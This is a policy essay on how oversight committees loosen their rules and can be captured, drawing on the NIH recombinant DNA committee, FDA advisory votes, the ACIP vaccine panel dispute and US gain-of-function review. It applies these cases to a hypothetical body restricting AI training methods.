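The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. It repeatedly loosened its rules within a few years. Historians still disagree about why, even though the committee left a huge public record.

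Recombinant DNA is DNA that someone has joined from different sources, usually so that a living cell will copy it. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the controversy over it to an experiment that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning in 1971. Berg wanted to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Part of the plan was to put viral genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part after another biologist telephoned to object.

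New enzymes soon made such combinations easy. In July 1974 a small committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small loops of bacterial DNA) or to the DNA of other viruses. Nobody had been hurt, and the case for the moratorium was based on conjecture.

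About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. On the second day James Watson, who had helped to write the 1974 request for it, called for it to end. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. That is still the best question to ask when someone proposes loosening a restriction. Two British researchers had brought some relevant evidence from experiments, which suggested that K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. But Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous.

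The Asilomar conference voted to let most work resume under safeguards, with only four or five hands raised against. The safeguards included sealed laboratories and "biological containment", meaning the use of microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists had learned little about the danger itself, but they had a new idea for reducing it. A safeguard can justify a revision if somebody has shown that it works, but one of the safer viruses existed only as a design at the time. The later rules addressed this by requiring survival data before NIH would certify a specially weakened strain.

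The RAC held its first meeting the day after the conference, and NIH issued its guidelines in the summer of 1976. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves in airtight cabinets. The guidelines specified the level and type of microbe required for each kind of experiment. They also prohibited some research, including cloning the genes for potent toxins, spreading certain kinds of drug resistance, and releasing recombinant organisms into the environment.

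The rules bound only NIH-funded laboratories, although other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, and none reached the floor of either chamber.

### Five years of loosening

The guidelines contained no procedure for changing them. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this omission made any proposal to revise them look like a violation. In June 1977, participants at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

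NIH then took 18 months to act on it. It published one set of proposed changes in September 1977 and another in July 1978. The second came with a document explaining each change and why NIH had rejected certain alternatives. According to Talbot, NIH mailed this to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing. The revised guidelines of December 1978 lowered containment for most work and exempted the experiments that seemed safest. They also let anyone propose a further change, which NIH had to publish at least 30 days before the RAC debated it in an open meeting. The RAC grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health.

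After that, changes came about every three months. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, lists the main ones.

- January 1980: NIH lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, and most researchers using it now had to notify only a committee at their own institution.
- November 1980: NIH lowered containment again and simplified notification.
- July 1981: NIH exempted research with K-12 and a few other microbes from the guidelines.
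- April 1982: NIH simplified what remained. The guidelines stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH money, and certain experiments still needed approval in advance.

In 1981, five years after the first guidelines, an exemption for work with the E. coli strain K-12 freed as many as about 80% of recombinant DNA studies, the share that used the strain. The 1982 version replaced the outright prohibitions on the remaining dangerous work with advance review.

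In the best known of NIH's experiments on the risks, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 inside a P4 laboratory. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and neither group caught the virus. Some purified preparations of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Supporters of looser rules emphasized that the bacteria had not infected the mice, while critics were more concerned that cloned viral DNA could still be infectious.

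The team published these results in 1979, and NIH issued its first general plan for assessing the risks that April, both after the revision of December 1978. So the first big loosening was based mainly on expert judgement and older studies of K-12, while the decisions of 1980 and 1981 could also draw on experiments designed for the purpose.

Experience also counted. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. If a million independent trials produce no accidents, the true rate is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. That is strong evidence about the work people were doing, but it covers only accidents that somebody would have noticed, and it is much weaker evidence about experiments the rules had prevented.

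### Learning or steering

Berg and Fredrickson saw this as a committee learning from experience. They thought scientists were right to be careful when they knew little and to relax as they learned more. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* (2018) also attributes the looser guidance to a better understanding of the risks. Walters adds that the caution probably delayed research by two or three years at most.

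The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that policy did not simply follow the facts. She treats the Falmouth meeting as part of a "politics of risk assessment" and contends that much scientific uncertainty remained when the controls were relaxed. Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar who served on a citizens' panel that reviewed the research for the city of Cambridge, and later on the RAC, made a related criticism in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), arguing that biologists had kept control of the problem by defining it as a technical question about laboratory hazards.

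Critics had good reasons for suspicion. The RAC's original 14 members were all scientists. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) recounts that Roy Curtiss, a leading researcher in the field, warned at a public hearing in 1976 that people might think scientists had a vested interest in the rules. He suggested consulting a wider range of people, but the guidelines closely followed the scientists' recommendations. In 1980, while NIH was easing the rules on K-12, the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms and a new federal law helped universities patent publicly funded inventions. The RAC began reviewing large-scale production plans from companies such as Genentech, and Fredrickson later said he was pleased that the committee had helped prevent manufacturing delays.

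The Falmouth consensus was also narrower than the concern raised in 1974. Berg's committee had worried that *E. coli* might pass new DNA to other bacteria in the gut, with unpredictable effects. Showing that K-12 itself cannot become a pathogen doesn't rule out such transfer, although a strain that survives poorly has fewer chances to pass DNA on.

But the steering account does not easily explain what happened in 1981. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, and Allan Campbell, who had attended it, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. If scientists and industry had controlled the RAC, it would likely have adopted this proposal. Instead a working group rejected the voluntary code, and in February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules mandatory. Fredrickson and the RAC's chairman, a former congressman, had also resisted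 proposals to abolish the committee. Wright could fairly reply that little was at stake once most experiments were exempt.

Other countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, but this doesn't show whether the changes were justified. Scientists everywhere had read the same evidence, but governments everywhere were also competing for the same industry. Wright's *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* traces the rise and fall of controls in the United States and Britain.

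Overall, the learning view seems right about K-12. The scientific case was good, NIH published its reasons, and the exemption has lasted. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still lists cloning in K-12 as exempt, except for DNA from the two most dangerous groups of disease agents. Wright and Krimsky are more persuasive about the process. The people who would benefit had the most influence over which hazards the experts considered, and nobody had said in advance what finding would keep the rules in place.

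The fact that recombinant DNA turned out to be safe doesn't show which of the two accounts is right, because a committee that loosened its rules for bad reasons could have been lucky. Fredrickson similarly thinks people should judge Asilomar by what the participants knew at the time.

### Gene therapy and the end of the review

By 1982 the RAC had little left to do. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a presidential commission's report that year suggested that the RAC review experiments that put recombinant DNA into people. The RAC agreed in 1983 to help NIH respond to the report, and a working group under Walters later wrote the questions that researchers would have to answer. This was partly what the political scientists call conversion, since a committee created to protect the public from escaped bacteria now protected patients. It also tightened oversight, because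 researchers faced a new public review.

The first proposal for a trial came before the RAC in 1989. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (2026) traces how scrutiny then gradually declined. From 1995, NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which could itself stop trials, jointly chose which proposals the RAC would see. Harold Varmus, then NIH's director, tried to abolish the committee in 1996. After objections from groups including the American Society for Microbiology, NIH (1996) proposed keeping it but cutting it from 25 members to 15. Scrutiny increased again after Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999.

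After another decade of research, NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether the RAC still needed to review individual trials. The institute recommended limiting review to novel trials, and NIH adopted that approach in 2016. In August 2018 NIH proposed ending the reviews because they duplicated the FDA's work. The change took effect in April 2019, and NIH renamed the committee and gave it a broader role advising on emerging biotechnology.

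The reduction in the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's (RAC) review of gene therapy looks mostly like justified revision. Researchers knew much more about gene therapy by 2016 than in 1989, an outside panel had examined the question, and the FDA could still block a dangerous trial. But the public lost access to the review of proposals, which the RAC conducted openly and the FDA conducts in private. Eliminating duplicate review also reduces costs, but that justifies removing a check only if the remaining one examines the same issues.

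### Four tests

The RAC's history suggests four things to look for when a committee loosens a boundary.

- Evidence named in advance: before the results came in, the committee said which findings would justify loosening and which would not.
- Published reasons: it explained the change, including the objections and alternatives it rejected.
- Equal access to tightening: a stricter rule needed no more votes, time or proof than a looser one.
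- Disinterested proposers: the people who asked for the change did not stand to gain from it, or someone without a stake checked their case.

| Loosening | Evidence named in advance | Published reasons | Equal access to tightening | Disinterested proposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1978 revision | No | Yes, in detail | Unclear: no procedure for either | No, but with wide public comment |
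| July 1981 K-12 exemption | Partly: a plan of experiments, but no known pass mark | Yes | Yes, on paper | No |
| 2016 limits on gene therapy review | No | Yes | Doubtful | Mostly: an outside panel advised it |

The K-12 exemption began with a letter from representatives of the institutional biosafety committees, the local bodies that oversaw recombinant DNA work at each university. They knew the research well, but they belonged to the institutions doing it, and the exemption would reduce their work. In 2016 NIH let similar local committees decide whether a gene therapy trial met the criteria for RAC review. A hospital that wanted to start a trial quickly would therefore have some influence over whether outsiders examined it in public.

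It would be a mistake for a committee to ignore every proposal from people with a stake in the outcome, because they often know the most about the proposed change. They also don't always ask for looser rules. At Asilomar, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis was the only member of the virus working group to hold out for stricter conditions on research like his own. When a proposal does benefit the people making it, the committee can have someone else repeat the key experiment or argue the opposite case.

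It is hard to tell from written procedures whether people who want stricter rules have the same access as people who want looser ones. After 1978 anyone could propose either kind of change through the same process, yet almost every major change to the laboratory rules over the next four years loosened them. That could mean the original rules were much too strict, as most biologists believed, or that only people who wanted looser rules had the time and motive to use the procedure. An outsider could check by looking at what happened to proposals for stricter rules. In June 1982, for example, the RAC turned down a proposal to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons, explaining publicly that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work.

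Some AI rules could pass the advance-evidence test fairly easily. If a restriction body fixed the cut-off for its copying test before anyone submitted a training method, it would have little room to change its standard after seeing a result it disliked. A general loosening of the rules would be harder to test. Martin and Rowe could use mice instead of people, and a P4 laboratory could contain the bacteria if the experiment went badly. AI researchers may not have a substitute as good as the mouse, since the benefits of some methods appear only in large training runs.

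Restrictions can also block the research needed to revise them. Fredrickson thought the Asilomar rules had hampered efforts to measure the risks they addressed. An AI restriction body would have the same difficulty unless it could license a few secure laboratories to study prohibited methods. It would also need to decide beforehand what findings would be required to loosen or tighten the restrictions.

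## Capture by the people the rules restrain

A restriction body could permit all ten of the new training methods it ruled on for reasons other than capture, though it would look captured to its critics.

- Honest error: the members forecast badly, perhaps because the methods only help in large training runs and nobody had tried one.
- Agreement: the companies were right that the methods hardly mattered.
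- Lawful political direction: the governments that created the body openly told it to accept more risk for the sake of medicine.

Capture in the sense used so far requires repeated steering, and a run of lenient rulings doesn't show that anybody steered.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more narrowly, as steering that favours the regulated industry and happens "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in Wallach's review of the book). This excludes steering by politicians. The broader definition includes them because a government that wants its own country's companies to win can loosen a boundary as easily as the companies can.

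### Stigler's theory and the problem of proof

The modern theory of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 essay *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that industries often want regulation because a government can keep out their competitors. Carpenter and Moss describe his method as working backwards from how a regulation operates to what its designers wanted to achieve.

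If Stigler is right, capture can tighten a boundary as well as loosen it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi saw something similar in American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. He noted in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes once they complied, presumably because the cost of complying now deterred newcomers. A list of permitted training methods could work the same way. A company whose methods were already on the list would benefit if the body took years to add anyone else's, and the resulting boundary would look strict. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this, since technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though they had not faced a ban with a list of exceptions.

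Stigler's method can make capture too easy to find, though. Carpenter and Moss point out that a rule may stay unchanged because the public likes it, or because American institutions make any policy hard to change. They are also sceptical about a letter that scholars have repeatedly cited as evidence that the railways captured the Interstate Commerce Commission. In the letter, written in 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and he expected it to side with the railways more and more as it aged. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture.

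Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest required, then show that decisions repeatedly departed from it and that the industry caused the departure. Even the first step is difficult for AI research, because people who disagree about the danger will disagree about which rulings served the public.

Near the end of the same book, Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, in which regulation does the public more harm than good, from weak capture, in which it does less good than it could. They suspect that most regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. So evidence of some capture is seldom a good reason to abolish a regulator.

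That is less reassuring for research than for railways, because a commission that sets a bad fare can correct it the next year, but nobody can withdraw a training method after its inventor has published it. A restriction body that wrongly permitted one dangerous method in ten would be only weakly captured under this definition. If that one method were as important as the transformer, stopping the other nine might not matter much.

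### How companies could steer an AI restriction body

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development. The low end counts only technical staff at the leading companies. Including every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company would raise the total to tens of millions, but few of those people could advance the frontier or judge whether a new training method would do so.

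Most of the people who can judge new methods are people the rules would restrain. If there were 20,000 such experts, and nine in ten worked for a regulated company, owned shares in one or hoped to be hired by one, 2,000 would be left to advise all the governments, universities and nonprofits that want independent advice.

The shortage would affect appointments first. A government choosing someone for the Research Controls division in MIRI's draft would probably ask its own country's AI experts for names. A company could then quietly object to the two strictest people on the shortlist, which would serve it nearly as well as getting an employee appointed. Nobody who later studied the division's votes would be able to tell.

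Companies would also supply most of the body's information. If a company claims that a new method saves only 4% of computation, the figure comes from experiments that it chose, ran and decided to submit. The body could repeat the small experiments, but a large training run might cost more than its annual budget. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names rapid innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and AI has all three. Scher suggests using AI systems to screen companies' code for restricted research, but warns that it would be hard to ensure they did it well. If the best screening systems came from the companies under inspection, the body would depend on those companies for its screening tools as well as its data.

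Members may also think about their next job. Carpenter and Moss describe an American telecommunications regulator that made a series of decisions favourable to the industry. Just over a year later, a commissioner whose vote had been pivotal left to become a vice-president at a regulated company. They find capture plausible but unproven, since the commissioner might have voted the same way with no job in prospect.

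A strict ban on AI research would weaken this route to capture by shrinking the industry that could hire the committee's members. Scher's informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A body that mostly monitored research and prohibited little would leave large, rich companies able to hire its members. Even under a strict ban, a member who expected it to end in five years might think about who would be hiring then.

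Finally, members want other people's respect. Kwak calls the resulting influence cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. He argues that before the 2008 crisis, the financial sector partly won over federal agencies by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. In ProMarket's summary of his three mechanisms, regulators more readily adopt the views of people in their own group, people with higher status, and people they know socially.

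All three seem likely in AI. An official who had studied with a company's chief scientist would share a vocabulary with him and probably some friends. Auditors stationed inside a company would see its researchers every day and their own colleagues much less often. To prohibit a clever method, an official would have to tell someone he admires that years of work are too dangerous to continue.

Cultural capture is also the hardest kind to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says the difficult part of writing the chapter was separating cultural capture from plain ideology. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have too many possible causes. An AI restriction body could test for one part of cultural capture, deference to status, by hiding applicants' names from half of its reviewers and checking whether famous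 laboratories did better with the reviewers who saw the names. This test would miss a belief that all the reviewers shared.

### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

The best measurements of how members' interests relate to their votes come from medicine. The FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs and records the experts' votes and financial interests. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

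She estimated odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with financial ties votes for the drug's sponsor with the odds for a member without ties. The last column below converts each ratio into a voting rate, assuming that half of the members without ties vote for the sponsor.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Illustrative share voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 50% |
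| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

Two earlier studies, one commissioned by the FDA in 2009, found no significant link between committee members' financial ties and their votes. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) attributes the new result to a much larger data set. It also reports that members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it, and had no ties to other firms, tended to vote more favourably.

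The numbers don't show that the money changed anyone's mind. A company is likely to invite researchers who already think well of its drug onto its advisory board, and they might have voted for it anyway. A rough calculation from the published p-values also suggests that the gap between one tie and several (1.49 versus 1.16) could easily be chance.

If the contrast is real, it has a few possible explanations. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that people with several ties may depend less on any one firm, or may be more expert or more sceptical. She also warned that a biased adviser could collect extra ties to look independent.

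Competition could also explain it. When a committee votes on one company's drug, a member with a stake in a rival has a reason to vote no. An AI restriction body would sometimes face similar cases, such as a request from one company to use its own secret method. But a proposal to loosen the boundary for everyone would benefit all the leading companies at once, and a member with shares in four of them would have more reason to vote yes than a member with shares in one. A rule that treated several ties as safer than one would therefore fail on the most important decisions.

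Biased votes don't always change the result. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) covers research arguing that conflicts have little effect on the outcome of drug committee votes. That is plausible when few members have conflicts. At the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13% of the people present reported one, which would be two members in a committee of 15. If each was ten percentage points likelier to support the sponsor, the sponsor would gain a fifth of a vote on average. With 12 such members out of 15, which is easy to imagine in AI, the sponsor would gain more than one vote, and at the rate for advisory-board members it would gain four.

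Appointing members of the public to a committee offers limited protection against capture, because they may have ties to industry too. The FDA's committees usually include one patient representative and one consumer representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At about 11% of the meetings, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review.

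Representatives often didn't disclose these links at the meeting, and the disclosures didn't cover the groups' donors. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the links affected votes, and a patient group can take a company's money and still want what patients want. But companies can fund AI charities and university centres just as easily, so a restriction body that reserved seats for civil society would have to ask who funds the organisations that fill them.

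### What companies tell American agencies about AI

Research on industry influence over AI policy has mostly relied on interviews and argument. Wei and colleagues, for example, interviewed 17 policy experts in 2024 about how companies might capture AI regulation. Interviews are a good way to learn which channels of influence experts worry about, but they can't show how much each one matters.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, measured part of the information channel by extracting the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal notices about AI, mostly proposed rules and requests for information. Businesses cited the least of any type of organisation, the opposite of what one would expect if companies were swamping agencies with technical material. At equal length, university comments contained 2.4 times as many citations as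 business comments, and civil society comments 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. This is evidence against the simplest version of the concern, but most of the concern remains. Trade associations, which usually represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may rely on their associations to cite the law. Tran and colleagues also note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

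Citation counts also can't measure what only a company knows. An academic who wants to persuade an agency has to cite published work, while a company can describe what happened in its own data centre and rely on its reputation. An AI restriction body would need this unpublished information but would seldom have an independent study to compare it with.

Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research they review found that businesses have more influence than most commenters. Companies seem to have the means to steer AI rules, but apparently nobody has yet measured how often they succeed.

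### The replacement of the vaccine committee

Politicians can also steer a committee, sometimes in the name of ending capture. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines, and insurers and some states rely on its advice to decide what to cover. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026) reports that he had called them a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas".

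He replaced them in about two days and without the normal vetting, according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* by Your Local Epidemiologist, a newsletter that opposed the changes. The new committee weakened the recommendations for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns and for COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the government also cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children, without even the new committee voting on it.

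The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees, the votes the new committee had taken, and the January cuts. The academy's announcement, *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026), describes the order as preliminary and based on a likely breach of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to be balanced. Murphy wrote that, even on a generous reading, only six of the fifteen members at the time appeared to have "any meaningful experience in vaccines".

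The government appealed only the part of Murphy's order about appointments. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals court said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The appeal was still pending at the end of October and the government was looking for new members, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in The Defender, the outlet of a campaign group that has tried to join the case against Murphy's order. The committee had not met since December 2025.

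It is reasonable to call this political capture, though the case isn't simple. An elected government may appoint advisers who share its outlook, and Kennedy's supporters would say he was correcting a bias. The drug committee votes give his stated concern some support, since financial ties can go along with favourable votes. But that concern would justify removing the members who had ties, or barring them from particular votes. It does not explain why the replacements needed so little experience with vaccines, or why the January cuts bypassed the committee.

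The plaintiffs only had to show that the government had probably broken rules about balance and procedure, which is much easier than proving a motive, so Murphy did not have to decide whether anyone had captured the committee. An AI restriction body would be easier to defend in court if its founding text specified the expertise its members need and set rules for how a government chooses and removes them.

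The court's intervention also stopped the committee's work. The government says ACIP has too few members to issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. A government that wanted faster AI could cause such a stoppage deliberately. If research were allowed unless a committee prohibited it, the government would only need to leave the committee's seats empty to prevent new prohibitions.

### Doing without interested experts

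One objection to preventing capture by excluding everyone with a stake in the industry is that the remaining members wouldn't understand what they were regulating. David Shlaes, a former head of infectious disease research at the drug company Wyeth, raised this problem for antibiotic panels in "Conflict of Interest vs. Competent Advice", which ACSH's *FDA advisory panels* (2014) discusses. His industry background gives him a reason to hold this view, but doesn't make it wrong.

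The FDA has handled conflicts of interest with waivers. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes two conditions the agency applied in the 2000s: the interest had to be too small to be likely to affect the member's service, and the agency's need for the member had to outweigh the conflict. The second condition would be a poor safeguard in AI, because a committee needs members more when their expertise is scarce, so the best-connected researchers would qualify most easily.

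Medicine, at least, seems able to staff drug committees without relying entirely on experts with conflicts of interest. About half of the meetings in Pham-Kanter's data included someone with a reported conflict, but most of the people at a typical meeting had none. Medicine has thousands of specialists in universities and public hospitals, many of whom treat patients with the drugs in question. AI has fewer comparable experts, and academics who lack AI companies' computing power can't easily repeat those companies' largest experiments.

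But a voting panel is small. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had 25 voting members at its largest, and the 2,000 people imagined above should include 25 who could serve, even if some are a year or two out of date. Staffing would be a bigger problem, because a body that tested new methods, reviewed papers and kept auditors inside companies might need several hundred specialists, and it would compete for them with employers who could pay far more.

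Interested experts could still give evidence without voting. A company's scientists could explain a method in public, hand over the code and answer questions from people who don't work for the company. They would keep a good deal of influence. Kanter and Mankowitz quote the FDA's view that a member's main impact comes from what he or she adds to the discussion. But other experts can challenge a public argument much more easily than a vote. The objection therefore supports hearing from interested experts much more strongly than it supports letting them vote.

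Excluding financial interests would also change the balance of opinion. The National Academies, the main scientific advisers to the US government, distinguished "intellectual bias" from financial conflicts in *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter about the FDA's committees. Many of the experts without a stake in AI companies work on safety, and some are convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone. A panel made up mostly of such people would probably resist pressure from industry, but it might also ignore good evidence that a restriction was pointless. Companies would certainly accuse it of this, and a hostile government could use the complaint to justify replacing the panel.

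The shortage of independent experts would be worst when the body was writing its first definitions. If a ban held, people who left the companies could sell their shares and find other work, and their knowledge would go out of date more slowly than it does now. Within a few years the body might have a much better choice of members, but by then it would have made many of its most important decisions.

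## Boundaries that exist only on paper

A committee can also fail because its boundary exists only on paper and has never stopped much research. According to the third premise, outsiders can easily mistake such a boundary for one that works.

A boundary can exist only on paper for different reasons. American officials created a special review for research that makes dangerous pathogens worse, but hardly any research reached it. An exemption in the whaling convention let governments permit what a later moratorium banned. American universities review proposed experiments on animals, but two committees can reach unrelated decisions on the same proposal.

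### A review that hardly anything reached

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The experiments suggested that a few mutations might change that.

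The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel, saw the work only after both teams had written it up. In December 2011 it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. Flu researchers then agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals published both papers within three months.

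The board did have new information. Fouchier had made it clearer that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, and officials had found no workable way to share the details only with people who needed them. But Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed the reversal on Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that the meeting had given members a one-sided picture. Either way, the board came in too late to restrict the research and could only affect who read about it.

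In 2014, federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. After these incidents, the government tried to act earlier in the process. That October it paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. NIH identified 21 affected projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a permanent review process called the Framework.

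The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the most detailed account of how the Framework worked, *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023). A funding agency such as NIH screened the proposals it wanted to fund and had to refer any that were "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" to a group of HHS officials. The group weighed the risks and benefits against eight criteria and sent back a recommendation, which the funding agency could ignore.

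By September 2022, almost five years after the Framework began, the group had reviewed three proposals, all about influenza. Two were projects that the 2014 pause had stopped. By July 2025 the group had reviewed four, according to GAO's *HHS Should Publicly Share More Information on How Risk Is Assessed* (2026). Researchers changed three of the four to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the other.

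Four is a small number, but it's hard to say what it should have been. NIH told GAO that it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving 15 especially dangerous agents and toxins. Most of those probably didn't try to make an agent or toxin more dangerous, so they are a poor comparison. The 21 projects from the 2014 pause are a better one, since the pause covered similar experiments on only a few kinds of virus.

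GAO found that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials said the criteria were clear enough, but the NIH institute that made all the referrals had written its own guidance, which told staff to refer doubtful cases. The HHS group couldn't correct a funding agency that read the phrase narrowly, because the group saw only the cases that agencies referred.

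The definition of a potential pandemic pathogen was narrow too, covering only pathogens likely both to spread widely among people and to cause serious disease. NIH had funded experiments, through the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, in which scientists in Wuhan gave one bat coronavirus the spike proteins of others. In a 2021 letter to Congress, NIH said it had judged this work to be outside the Framework because nobody had shown that those bat viruses infected people. Mice given one of the altered viruses became sicker than mice given the original. The viruses were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have turned into it. Because the definition relied on what scientists already knew about a virus, it worked badly for experiments designed to find out more.

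Outsiders learned of the problems in stages. In early 2019 a journalist at *Science* reported that HHS had quietly approved two flu projects, and some scientists objected to the secrecy. Congress got a full account of the missing standard in January 2023, five years after the Framework began, and only because its auditors at GAO could interview officials and read internal documents. Even GAO could not assess the reviewers' expertise, because HHS kept the group's membership confidential, citing threats to staff. By December 2025 HHS had still not implemented GAO's 2023 recommendations.

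### The ban that replaced it

The White House wrote a broader policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait.)

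The science office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 28 July, almost eleven months late. Because the default was suspension, the delay kept research stopped, whereas a permissive default would have let all of it continue.

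| Rule | Work covered | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, 2014 | Experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease | 21 |
| HHS Framework, 2017 | Enhancement of pathogens already likely to cause a pandemic | 4 referred by July 2025 |
| Suspension, 2025 | Possible dangerous gain-of-function research on a much wider range of agents | 40, about half on tuberculosis |

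Most of the variation probably comes from the wording and how officials read it, since the amount of dangerous research is unlikely to have fallen by four fifths and then risen tenfold. Someone who knew only that the United States had special oversight of such research throughout the period would have missed these changes.

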